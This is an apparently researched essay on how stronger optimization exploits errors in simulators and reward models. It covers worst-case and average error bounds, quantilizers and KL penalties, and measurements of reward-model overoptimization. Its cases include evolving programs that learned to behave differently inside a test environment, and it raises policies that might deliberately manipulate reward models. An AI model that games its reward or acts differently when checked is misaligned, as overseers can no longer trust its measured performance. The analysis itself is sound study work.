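| Franka Panda arm (WoVR) | 46 of 90 | 58 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| AgileX Piper arm (WoVR) | 14 of 90 | 17 of 90 | 26 of 90 |
| G1 robot (HaWMPO) | 27 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 32 of 40 |

The earlier method is WMPO in the first two rows and WoVR in the last. The improvement on the Franka arm is too large to be luck. On the G1, HaWMPO had three more successes than WoVR, and chance would produce a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time if the two methods were equally good.

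In their best-known result, Yin and colleagues report that fine-tuning in their world model improved real-world success rates by up to 65%. They give the baseline in one place as the policy before fine-tuning and in another as fine-tuning in a comparison world model, so the size of the gain is hard to interpret. Each success rate comes from 20 trials on the robot.

These tests show whether training in a world model helped. To measure how far a policy had exploited the model, researchers would also need that policy's simulated success rate. Yin and colleagues compared simulated and real success for 18 policies and found a correlation of 0.88. But those policies had learned from human demonstrations, not from training in the world model. Such training could break the correlation, as it did in the simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues studied.

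## How fast accuracy must improve as search gets stronger

Yin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between simulated and real success across 18 policies. A search returns a single policy, chosen for its high score, so a strong correlation across many policies may be a poor guide to that one's real success. How accurate a simulator must be for a search depends on whether its accuracy holds for every candidate or only on average.

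### Accuracy for every candidate and accuracy on average

Suppose an engineer knows that every candidate's model error lies between −ε and ε. As before, c is the candidate with the highest simulated score and b is the one with the highest true performance. Then

T(c) ≥ S(c) − ε
S(c) ≥ S(b)
S(b) ≥ T(b) − ε

Together, these give T(c) ≥ T(b) − 2ε. The optimizer's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best candidate, however many candidates the search compares. The loss can come close to this limit. If ε is 1, a design truly worth 80 might score 79 while one truly worth 78.1 scores 79.1, so the optimizer picks the second and loses 1.9.

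A validation study usually supports a weaker claim, that the size of the error averages ε over conditions like those tested. Suppose the optimizer draws n candidates at random from those same conditions and keeps the one with the highest score. The size of that candidate's error can't exceed the sum of all n error sizes, which averages nε, so its expected size is at most nε. With n = 1,000, the expected size can be up to a thousand times the validated average.

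The earlier example with one overrated candidate in a million shows how large the difference can be. The average error ε was 0.00019 points, so for a million draws nε is 190, the full error of the overrated candidate. A million random draws have a 63% chance of including that candidate, so the expected error of the selected candidate is about 120.

If a search picks from n candidates, the simulator's average error must shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep the same limit on the chosen candidate's expected error. A worst-case error bound of ε can stay fixed as the search gets stronger because it applies to every candidate.

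### Rare exploits

For many simulators, the chosen candidate's expected error is much smaller than nε. For instance, if every candidate has an error of the same size, the chosen one does too. The expected error gets close to nε when a few candidates have most of the error and also the highest scores.

Suppose a fraction p of all candidates are exploits that outscore everything else. The best of n draws is then an exploit with probability

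1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is roughly np as long as np is small.

| Candidates drawn | 1 exploit in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

With 1,000 draws, making exploits ten times rarer cuts the chance of finding at least one from 63% to 9.5%. Increasing the search to 10,000 draws raises it back to 63%.

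A lower average error doesn't mean that exploits have become rarer. Suppose the simulator is off by 1 point for ordinary candidates and by 100 points for exploits, which make up one candidate in 1,000. The average error is about 1.1 points. If better physics cuts the ordinary errors to 0.1 and doesn't change the errors on exploits, the average falls to about 0.2, but a search finds exploits as often as before.

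Showing that exploits are rare also takes a very large number of random tests. For a search through a million candidates to have at most a 1% chance of finding an exploit, exploits must be rarer than about one in 100 million. An engineer who tests randomly chosen candidates would need about 300 million real tests without an exploit to be 95% confident of this. Testing all million candidates directly would take far fewer tests and make the simulator unnecessary. For a strong search, the evidence has to come from other sources, such as tests of the candidates the search prefers or physical knowledge that limits the simulator's errors.

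A real optimizer's draws are not independent, so its chance of finding an exploit also depends on the scores of nearby designs. Suppose a design has 20 on-or-off features and exactly one combination is an exploit. A random draw hits it about once in a million tries. If each correctly set feature raises the score a little, a search that switches one feature at a time and keeps the improvements finds the exploit in at most 21 simulations. If the designs around the exploit score no better than others, the scores don't guide the same search toward it, and the search will probably stop at an ordinary design. Feldt's braking software was even harder for such a search, because the score got worse on the way to the overflow.

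A more general measure is how many times more often the search ends at a candidate than a random draw from the validation conditions produces it. If this ratio is at most κ, the coverage constant, for every candidate, the expected error is at most κε. For the best of n independent draws, κ is at most n. In the example of the robot and the cup, κ was 18 by the end of training, and the average error had also grown 18-fold.

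### Picking from the top fraction

An engineer can also limit κ in advance. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to do this, called a quantilizer, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the options in a base distribution by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q (Carey, *When to use quantilization*, 2019).

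A quantilizer makes no candidate more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so if that distribution matches the validation conditions, the expected error is at most ε/q. Taylor proved that the quantilizer achieves the highest expected score of any rule that keeps the expected value of every possible cost to at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution.

If one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores everything else, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% returns an exploit 1% of the time. One that picks from the top 0.1% always returns an exploit, so the risk can reach the limit.

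The next table shows the average true performance under this rule, assuming that the simulator scores ordinary candidates exactly, that their performance is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that an exploit has a true performance of −50.

| Quantilizer picks from | 1 exploit in 1,000 | 1 exploit in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Top 1% | −2.6 | 2.1 |
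| Top 0.1% | −50 | −1.9 |

Narrowing the selection from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the average performance of the ordinary candidates chosen from about 1.8 to 2.7, but it makes picking an exploit ten times as likely. If one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, the top 10% is the best of the three settings. If exploits are ten times rarer, the engineer can pick from the top 1% at the same risk. The forum post *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* describes a related rule, under which selection gets stricter only as information about the score's reliability improves.

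All of this compares the quantilizer with a random draw from the base distribution, so that draw must itself be acceptable. Carey uses human behaviour as the base because people may forget to penalize some failures, but are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves. For an engineer, the natural base is past designs. A quantilizer built on them will stay close to them, but it will never produce a design that the base distribution excludes.

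### Policies that act many times

The calculations so far use one error per candidate. But a policy that controls a robot makes thousands of decisions, and the simulator can be wrong after each one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives worst-case and average bounds for this situation.

They assume that each step earns a reward between 0 and R_max, and that a reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ of its value, where γ is slightly below 1. The total, called the return, can't exceed R_max/(1 − γ). They measure the one-step error by the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and reality assign to any set of next states. For every policy, the gap between simulated and real return is then at most

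R_max / (1 − γ)² × largest one-step error

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because errors can occur at every step, and the other because each error can affect all later rewards. If γ is 0.99 and R_max is 1, the largest possible return is 100. A one-step error of 0.01 makes the bound 100 too, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible error in the predicted return.

The gap between simulated and real returns can be close to the bound. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step until it falls, the discount factor is 0.99, and the simulator never lets the robot fall. The simulated return is 100. If the real robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step, its return is about 50. If the chance is 0.1%, its return is about 91, and the gap is about 9, compared with a bound of 10.

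To guarantee that the gap is at most 10% of the largest possible return, the one-step error must be below 0.001 when γ is 0.99 and below 0.0001 when γ is 0.999. A task that lasts ten times as long needs a simulator ten times as accurate at each step. But the bound covers every policy, so it doesn't get worse when the optimizer tries more of them.

Dann and colleagues also prove a coverage lemma for simulators whose error is small only on average. Suppose no policy visits any combination of situation and action more than κ times as heavily as the data contain it. The gap is then at most κ times the average, over the data, of the one-step error multiplied by what an error can cost. For the measure of error used above, this becomes

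γ R_max / (1 − γ) × κ × average one-step error

Their κ compares a policy's total discounted visits to a situation with that situation's share of the data. Across all situations, those visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so when γ is 0.99, κ is at least 100 even if the policy behaves exactly as in the data. With an average one-step error of 0.0001, the bound is about 1 point out of 100. If the policy visits some situation 18 times as often as the data do, κ is at least 1,800 and the bound rises to about 18 points.

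If a policy can reach a situation missing from the data, no finite κ exists and the lemma gives no guarantee. Even when the data include every situation, κ can be very large if it must cover every possible policy. If there are a million situations, and for each one some policy could spend nearly all its time there, then at least one situation makes up at most a millionth of the data. The policy that stays there visits it about a million times as often as the data do.

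These bounds can be too pessimistic, because some errors don't affect the reward. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static will mispredict nearly every image, yet it can still give every policy the right return. They also show that, up to a constant, the gap can't exceed the largest total error any policy can encounter while acting in reality. This bound helps if the simulator's worst errors are in situations that policies can reach only briefly, and they base their proposed training method on it.

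### When one large error produces the highest score

The bounds above allow for errors in the worst possible places. An engineer who knows how the errors are distributed can often expect a better result. That result depends largely on the distribution's tail, which is how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A normal distribution has a light tail. In a power law, which has a heavy tail, an error twice as large is rarer only by a fixed factor, such as eight.

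Suppose true performance is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a candidate scores 10. It might have a performance of 5 and an error of 5, or a performance of 0 and an error of 10. If errors follow the same normal distribution, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second. If the density of errors instead falls with the fourth power of their size, the second is about 17,000 times as likely as the first. In that case, the top-scoring candidate probably has ordinary performance and an enormous error.

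*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, works out several such cases, mostly on the assumption that error and true performance are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption in two cases. The table shows how average true performance changes as selection is for ever higher scores.

| True performance | Model error | Relation between them | Average true performance |
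| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Normal | Independent | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Independent | Rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Independent | Rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Power law | Power law | Independent | Depends on which tail is heavier |
| Normal | Normal, with a smaller variance | Correlated | Keeps rising |
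| Exponential | Power law | Larger errors at low performance | Falls to the minimum |

In the second row, if the error averages 0.1, true performance levels off at about 0.90, so further search wastes time but does no harm. In the third row, further search undoes everything the earlier search achieved.

As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang advise against selecting a fraction of candidates smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) when errors have thick tails, where ρ is the correlation between score and true performance. With a correlation of 0.9, this limit is about half of all candidates. With 0.99, it is 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The formula equals the spread of the errors divided by the spread of true performance, so selecting a fraction ten times smaller requires errors ten times smaller. The same proportion holds for rare exploits. The limit is not a sharp threshold,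 however. In one of their examples, where errors and true performance both follow power laws, selection became harmful only at about one candidate in four million, although the formula gives a limit of one in 256.

Whether the errors are independent of true performance matters as much as how heavy their tails are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which selection makes average true performance fall without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of performance. This happens because extremely large errors are more common among the worst candidates. A validation study that checked only the average and spread of the errors would not reveal the problem.

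Majka and El-Mhamdi show that correlation does less harm when both quantities are jointly normal and true performance varies more than the error does. With Var for variance and Cov for covariance, the average true performance of candidates that score above a high threshold m is about

m × (Var(T) + Cov(T, e)) / (Var(T) + Var(e) + 2 Cov(T, e))

when both quantities average zero. If the error varies less than true performance, the top of this fraction is always positive, so a higher score still means a better candidate. Outside the validated region, the error may well vary more. Suppose true performance has a standard deviation of 1, the error has one of 2, and their correlation is −0.8, so the simulator tends to overrate bad designs. The fraction is then −1/3, and each extra point of score goes with a loss of a third of a point in reality. No heavy tail is involved.

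### Staying close to the original policy

Developers of language models often try to prevent exploits by keeping the trained policy close to the original one. They measure the distance with KL divergence, which compares how likely each policy is to produce the same outputs. Choosing the best of n draws from the original policy gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that keeping a policy close to the original, as measured by KL divergence, doesn't reliably stop it from exploiting error in the score if that error has a heavy tail. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence close to zero. If true performance has a light tail, these policies perform hardly any better than the original. Neither result requires the error to be independent of true performance.

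Suppose the original policy produces an error above 1 million once in a trillion outputs, and a new policy does so once in 100,000. These outputs alone add at least 10 points to the new policy's average score. Yet its KL divergence from the original is below 0.0002, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two draws. Its κ is very large because it makes the error 10 million times as common. A limit on KL divergence is therefore much weaker than a limit on κ when errors are rare and huge.

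Kwa and colleagues show that the result is much better if the error and true performance are independent and both have light tails. Weakening the KL penalty then makes true performance rise without limit, provided that performance has no upper limit. They find a similar contrast when someone keeps every output above a score threshold.

They also tested two reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. They scored 30,000 random sequences with one or both reward models, and 16,000 texts written by another language model with the larger reward model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They then used a gradient-based search to find a text that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. The original policy was very unlikely to write this text, so a policy that used it in 1% of answers would have a KL divergence of about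 13 from the original. The average score would rise by about 0.02.

These tests are evidence against catastrophic failures of this kind in the two models, but a sample of 16,000 can easily miss an exploit rarer than one in 5,000. Kwa and colleagues also concede that independence does not seem to hold in practice.

### Measurements on reward models

The best measurements of how accuracy and search strength interact come from reward models, because software can score millions of texts cheaply. The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth and used them to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against the smaller models and checked the results with the large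 one.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The true reward R, measured from the starting point, followed these curves:

best of n: R = d × (α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β log d)

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using searches with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. They attribute the β term, which eventually makes the true reward fall, mostly to extremal Goodhart. β shrank smoothly and roughly logarithmically as the reward models got larger.

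In the formula for the best of n, the true reward peaks at a distance of d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles both the peak reward and that distance. The best n rises far more, from about 30 to about 47,000 when α is 1 and β falls from 0.32 to 0.16. For these reward models, a moderate improvement in accuracy made a far stronger search worthwhile. Rare exploits, by contrast, have to become ten times rarer for every tenfold increase in search. The difference may arise because a reward model's errors tend to grow gradually as answers become less typical, while an isolated bug gives its full reward to the first candidate that triggers it.

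Gao and colleagues also compared language models of two sizes. The larger one did not exploit the reward model noticeably more, and the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so a more capable policy is not automatically a stronger optimizer. They also found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar result, so KL divergence can't be used to compare optimization strength across methods.

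The experiment is a limited analogy for simulators. All the models, including the one that stood in for the truth, had the same basic design, so they may have shared errors that the comparison couldn't reveal. Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may no longer hold if future policies can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

### How much data a stronger search needs

Gao and colleagues found that more training data made a reward model harder to exploit, but they found no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

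√min(log M, K)

The theory treats the true rewards of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. Even someone who knew which of these answers was best could gain only about as much as the best of 2M draws. Since K is roughly ln n for a large search, there is little point in making n much larger than M.

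They also prove that a suitable set of comparisons comes close to this limit. Their construction compares every pair within a group of about √(2M) answers, so it ranks only that many. M comparisons can therefore support a search over between √M and M candidates, and a search ten times as large needs 10 to 100 times as much data.

In the experiments, a model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true rewards. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then searched through up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, a curve based on √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true reward, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%.

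The exact formula is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. A curve based on log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest model, and it fitted slightly better than √log M when that model learned from noisy comparisons. For the two larger models with noiseless comparisons, statistical tests favoured √log M. Aouad and colleagues also found each peak using the true rewards, which someone using a reward model in practice can't see.

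The theory is optimistic because, in it, an answer that the data don't cover is worth as much as an average one. Searching too far is then merely useless, whereas a design that exploits a simulator's errors can be far worse than average. The theory may also be pessimistic in another way, because it assumes that people choose the comparisons without knowing anything about the rewards. It therefore doesn't cover data collected specifically where the search is heading.

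### When accuracy can keep pace

Accuracy keeps pace with search most easily when engineers can bound the error of every candidate the search can reach. To do this with tests, they need to know how quickly the error can change between tested points. Suppose it can change by at most 1 point per unit of distance, and the tests are one unit apart. With one variable, no candidate is more than half a unit from a test, so its error is at most 0.5 points larger than the nearest measured one. Halving this margin takes twice as many tests with one variable and about a million times as many with twenty. The bound also fails if the error changes faster than assumed, which a stall or a bug can cause.

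When engineers know only that exploits are rare, the risk that a search returns one depends on whether exploits become rarer faster than the search grows. Suppose a search has a 1% chance of returning an exploit today, and the number of candidates it considers doubles every year. If exploits become half as common each year, the risk stays at 1%. If they become only 30% rarer each year, the risk reaches about 25% after ten years and 79% after fifteen, even though the simulator has improved every year.

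A simulator may not need to become more accurate as search gets stronger if its errors have light tails, vary less than true performance, and don't grow in the direction of the search. A stronger search then still finds better candidates, although their scores increasingly overstate their true performance.

Accuracy falls behind when engineers improve the simulator only for conditions that the search leaves, or when very large errors are most common among the worst candidates. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the second case, halving every error doesn't prevent true performance from falling to its minimum, because the largest errors still belong to the worst candidates. Average true performance then sinks to any given low level at about half the score it took before.

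## What happened when simulators were made more accurate

Engineers who find an exploit usually correct the simulator and run the search again. The exploit may then disappear, remain with a smaller error, or be replaced by another that previously scored lower.

Suppose the best sound design scores 100 and is worth 100, while exploit X scores 180 but is worth 40. The next table shows what the search picks after various corrections. Exploits Y and Z exist only in the rows that mention them.

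| Correction | Design picked | Simulated score | True performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | X | 180 | 40 |
| Halve X's error | X | 110 | 40 |
| Cut X's error to a third | Sound design | 100 | 100 |
| Remove X's error, but Y remains | Y | 130 | 95 |
| Remove X's error, but Z remains | Z | 130 | 10 |

Halving X's error makes its score much more accurate, but the engineer still gets a design worth 40. A somewhat larger reduction removes the exploit. If another exploit replaces it, the new one may be almost harmless, like Y, or worse than the original, like Z.

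An exploit x beats the best sound design b only if S(x) is greater than S(b), which means

e(x) − e(b) > T(b) − T(x)

The search picks x over b only if the simulator overrates x, relative to b, by more than the difference in their real performance. If engineers reduce every error to at most 1 point in either direction, the search may still return an exploit, but the worst-case bound limits the loss to 2 points. Fixing nine out of ten exploits doesn't limit the loss in this way, because the remaining one may be the most harmful.

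### Patches that moved the exploit and patches that ended it

William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy carbon structures, ideally something new that resembled a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. They used an evolutionary search that scored candidates with a well-vetted model of the forces between the atoms. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the search put all the atoms at the same point in space.

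The anecdote doesn't give the model's formula, but some widely used formulas can fail in this way. One of them, the Buckingham potential, gives two atoms at distance r an energy such as

E = 0.75 × e^(14(1 − r)) − 1.75 / r⁶

where a distance of 1 is the normal spacing. The first term represents repulsion at close range and the second represents attraction. At the normal spacing, the energy is −1. At a fifth of that distance it is about +27,500, so the formula rightly keeps the atoms apart. But as r approaches zero, the repulsion levels off while the attraction grows without limit. At a tenth of the normal spacing, the energy is about −1.5 million. A search that moves atoms together gradually would be stopped by the barrier, but one that tries scattered positions can land on the other side of it.

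The physicists patched the model to prevent atoms from overlapping. The next search also produced structures with very low energy, but they broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

The first patch prevented overlapping atoms, but the model's remaining errors were still large enough for an impossible structure to outscore the real ones. This case only shows that the optimizer found a new exploit after one patch. A third version of the model might have worked, or the physicists might have needed many more patches.

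In other cases, a single patch was enough. During development of the video game *NERO*, in which players train robots that evolve as the game runs, the robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a little-known bug in the game engine and let them walk up vertical walls. Once the developers fixed the bug, the robots learned to walk around the walls. Karl Sims's creatures also evolved realistic movements after he patched his simulator.

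A bug may be easier to fix permanently than a poor approximation, because the rest of the code can be correct. An energy formula fitted to ordinary carbon could be wrong for many unusual arrangements of atoms, and patching it for one doesn't improve it for the others. Three anecdotes are too few to test this explanation.

Charles Ofria needed several attempts to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant at first, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

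Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. A mutant that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. With ten such mutants, the chance that at least one would pass was 99.9%, and a single survivor can be enough for the trait to spread.

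The test environment served as a simulator of the normal one. Making it more realistic made cheating harder but didn't end it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

### Checkerboards in structural design

Researchers in structural engineering traced one exploit to its mathematical cause and tried several remedies. It occurred in topology optimization, where an engineer divides a region into small squares and lets an optimizer choose which ones should contain material, often to get the stiffest structure for a given weight. The simulator uses finite elements, which means it calculates how far points called nodes move under a load and estimates the movement between them. In the simplest version, each square is one element with a node at each corner.

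These searches often produced checkerboard regions of solid and empty squares. People first took the pattern for some kind of optimal fine structure, as Sigmund and Petersson (1998) recall in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*. Díaz and Sigmund (1995), in *Checkerboard patterns in layout optimization*, later compared the pattern's simulated stiffness with that of evenly spread material and found that the checkerboard's was artificially high.

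Real squares that touch only at their corners can transmit hardly any load, because a corner has no width. In the simulator, the two squares share a node, which does transmit force. The resulting error can be calculated by stretching a large simulated checkerboard evenly. Each interior node belongs to two solid squares on opposite sides, which pull on it with equal and opposite forces. Because these forces balance, even stretching is the simulator's solution, and every solid square carries as much load as it would in a solid block. The checkerboard contains half as much material as the block, so it has exactly half the stiffness in every direction.

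Simple elements make a checkerboard of solid and nearly empty squares appear stiffer than a real one could be. In theory, a material that is half empty and equally stiff in every direction within the plane can have at most a quarter of the solid's stiffness. Heat flow allows a more direct comparison, because a checkerboard's exact conductivity is known to be the square root of the product of the two materials' conductivities. If the solid squares have a conductivity of 1 and the nearly empty ones 0.0001, the true value is 0.01, but the simple elements give 0.50, which is 50 times the true value.

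A finer grid normally reduces numerical error, but it doesn't correct the checkerboard's overestimated stiffness if the optimizer designs with the same squares that the simulator uses as elements. The calculated stiffness doesn't depend on the size of the squares, so the optimizer can still produce a finer checkerboard with the same overestimate. Refinement helps when the simulator divides each design square into several elements, because it can then represent how the material bends around a corner.

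Other researchers used elements with eight or nine nodes, which can bend in more ways. Sigmund and Petersson report that these mostly prevented checkerboards in one common method of topology optimization. In another, called SIMP, success depended on a setting. SIMP lets the optimizer choose densities between empty and solid, because that makes the search easier, but discourages them by making the simulated stiffness proportional to

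densityᵖ

With p = 3, half-dense material has only 12.5% of the solid's stiffness, so it is a poor use of weight. In an example from Díaz and Sigmund, the better elements prevented checkerboards only if p was below 2.29. At that value, half-dense material has about 20% of the solid's stiffness. If the optimizer was mainly choosing between half-dense material and the checkerboard, the checkerboard's simulated stiffness must also have been about 20%, down from 50% with simple elements. The better elements had reduced the error, but at p = 3 the checkerboard would still have seemed stiffer than half-dense material, and the optimizer would have chosen it again.

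These elements also take much more computing time, so many engineers kept the simple elements and added a filter. At each step, the optimizer calculates how much the score would improve if a square had more material. The filter replaces this figure with a weighted average over the square and its eight neighbours, which evens out differences between adjacent squares. It removes checkerboards very effectively. Sigmund and Petersson nevertheless criticize such rules of thumb because they may only yield "pictures that people want to see", and nobody knows which physical problem the optimizer has solved. They also reject smoothing the final image, which hides the pattern without correcting the error.

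Engineers also had a reason to restrict the design that was unrelated to simulator error. For a fixed weight, a structure with more and smaller holes is generally stiffer, so even with a perfect simulator, an optimizer could keep improving the design by adding finer detail. In one of Sigmund and Petersson's examples, increasing the number of elements from 600 to 5,400 produced a much more intricate structure rather than a sharper picture of the same one. Nobody can manufacture infinitely fine holes, so the engineer has to limit how fine they get.

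One such limit is on the total length of the edges between solid and empty areas. Suppose the design region is 1 metre square and the limit is 10 metres of edge. A full checkerboard of 1-centimetre squares has about 200 metres of edge, so the pattern can cover at most about 5% of the region. With 1-millimetre squares, a full checkerboard has about 2,000 metres of edge, so the same limit lets the pattern cover at most about 0.5%. Sigmund and Petersson explain that such restrictions in general make checkerboards arbitrarily weak as the grid gets finer.

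Later methods used better elements to describe designs in more detail. *High order multi resolution topology optimization* stores the design on a finer grid than the one used for the analysis, which saves a great deal of computing time. Its simulator is more capable than the early ones, but its optimizer can also produce details too fine for the simulator to model accurately. The simulator can still overestimate the stiffness of layouts with sharp contrasts between solid and empty areas, so the method uses a filter to set a minimum size for details.

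### A wing simulator that includes stall

Suppose the engineer in the wing example maximizes lift and allows angles of attack up to 16 degrees. Using the thin-airfoil formula, the search ends at 16 degrees, where the real lift coefficient is 0.47. If the simulator matched the published tables for the same wing, the search would end at about 11 degrees, where the coefficient is 1.07.

Lift is highest just before the stall, so a search using the improved simulator moves there, and the simulator must predict accurately where the stall begins. Suppose its predictions are right for a Reynolds number of 1 million, and the search picks 12 degrees, where the predicted lift coefficient is 1.12. If the wing operates at a Reynolds number of 360,000, it has already stalled at that angle and its lift coefficient is 0.48. The error is 0.64, compared with 3.85 when the search used the formula and picked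 45 degrees. But the wing has less than half the lift it would have had at 45 degrees, although it also has far less drag.

The engineer can guard against a small error in the stall angle without losing much lift. At a Reynolds number of 700,000, choosing 10 degrees instead of 11 loses only about 4%.

Stall is much harder to predict for a real airliner. Before landing, the crew extends slats in front of the wing and flaps behind it, and air flows through the gaps between these parts. Since 2010, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics has held workshops where teams simulate the same high-lift wings and, in most cases, compare their results with wind tunnel measurements. *High-Lift Prediction Workshops* (Rumsey, 2024) reviews the first four.

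| Year | Sets of results | Finest grids | Some of the findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 39 | About 50 to 200 million points or cells | More spread near the stall, which some teams predicted too early |
| 2013 | 48 | Somewhat finer | Most simulations without slat brackets had lift rising well past the stall |
| 2017 | 79 | 119 to 416 million cells in one test case | Close agreement at low angles, very large scatter near maximum lift |
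| 2022 | 184 | 200 million to over 1 billion cells | Wide spread between programs even as grids became finer |

The workshops used several aircraft models and changed the test cases each time, so the table doesn't measure progress on a single problem. In 2013, most teams that left out the slat brackets, the small parts that hold the slats in place, predicted that lift would keep rising after the real wing had stalled. The thin-airfoil formula has the same error, even though these teams' simulators were far more detailed. An optimizer that used such a simulator would again have gone past the stall.

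Most of these teams used RANS, a method that calculates the average flow and represents turbulence with a simplified model. Rumsey concludes that RANS appears unable to predict maximum lift accurately and consistently. When it gave a reasonable total in 2017, this was usually because errors partly cancelled. The simulated air separated too much from the outer part of the wing and too little near the root. An optimizer that reshaped the outer wing could upset this balance, and its score would then include an error that the original comparison had hidden.

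A search also depends on the predicted differences between designs. At the first workshop, teams simulated a wing with its flap at 25 degrees and then at 20. Near maximum lift, the simulations as a group greatly overstated the effect of the change. In 2017, simulations predicted the effect of adding an engine housing fairly well, except near maximum lift.

At high angles of attack, the result can depend on how the calculation starts. A simulation that starts from undisturbed air may settle on a solution with too much separated flow and too little lift, while one that starts from the solution at a lower angle may avoid this. The same design can therefore get two different scores, and an optimizer may select a design because of how its simulation started rather than because it performs better.

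Coding mistakes explained part of the disagreement. In a simpler test in 2017, only 6 of 19 programs appeared to implement a standard turbulence model correctly. In a similar test in 2022, all but two of the submitted solutions looked acceptable. The programs that passed still disagreed widely about the full aircraft. Rumsey mentions the hypothesis that they would need far finer grids to agree.

The fifth workshop, in August 2024, gave more attention to methods that calculate the larger swirls of turbulence directly. Ashton, Batten and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid RANS/LES TFG*, attribute the wider use of these methods partly to faster computers. Rumsey considers these methods more promising than RANS for high lift. But *HLPW5 WMLES TFG*, a set of slides from one of the High Lift Prediction Workshop's working groups, reports scattered results for wings with no strip to fix where the smooth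 flow becomes turbulent. The group thought the results might converge with finer grids, but couldn't tell whether they would converge to the correct answer.

The workshops tested designs that people had chosen. Nobody had searched for the wing whose performance a particular simulator overestimated most, so errors on an optimized wing could be larger.

### Exact arithmetic and formal proof

In mathematics, people can sometimes remove a scoring program's error completely. AlphaEvolve repeatedly exploited errors in approximate scoring programs, and Georgiev and colleagues avoided this in several problems by making the scoring exact.

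One problem is to find how often a given number of lines can pass through a given number of points. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so if a line misses a point by 10⁻¹⁷, the program may count it as a hit. A search for as many hits as possible could therefore produce an arrangement full of near misses. The researchers required points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slope and intercept were ratios of whole numbers, so that a program could check each hit exactly. However, some arrangements of points and lines can't meet these requirements, so this search could never find them.

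Another approach is to make the numerical error so small that a theorem can guarantee an exact solution. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve proposed positions for the spheres, and the scoring program added up the overlaps. Rounding often kept the total from reaching zero, but if the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, the researchers could prove that an arrangement with no overlaps existed nearby. They used this method to raise the best known lower bound in eleven dimensions from 592 to 593.

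A formal proof can also cover cases that nobody has tested. Kakeya sets in a finite grid contain a line in every direction, and mathematicians want them to be as small as possible. The coordinates in this grid wrap around after a prime number p, as hours do on a clock. AlphaEvolve looked for a recipe that worked for every prime of a certain kind, but the scoring program could try only some of them. For three dimensions, it found a recipe whose sets contain

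p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4. For p = 5, this is 53 of the 125 points in the grid.

Even if the formula holds for several primes, it might fail for the next one, just as a simulator validated at several speeds might fail at another. A second AI system derived a proof that covers every prime of this kind, and a third translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In four dimensions, the argument was too hard for the third system, so the researchers had to check it by hand.

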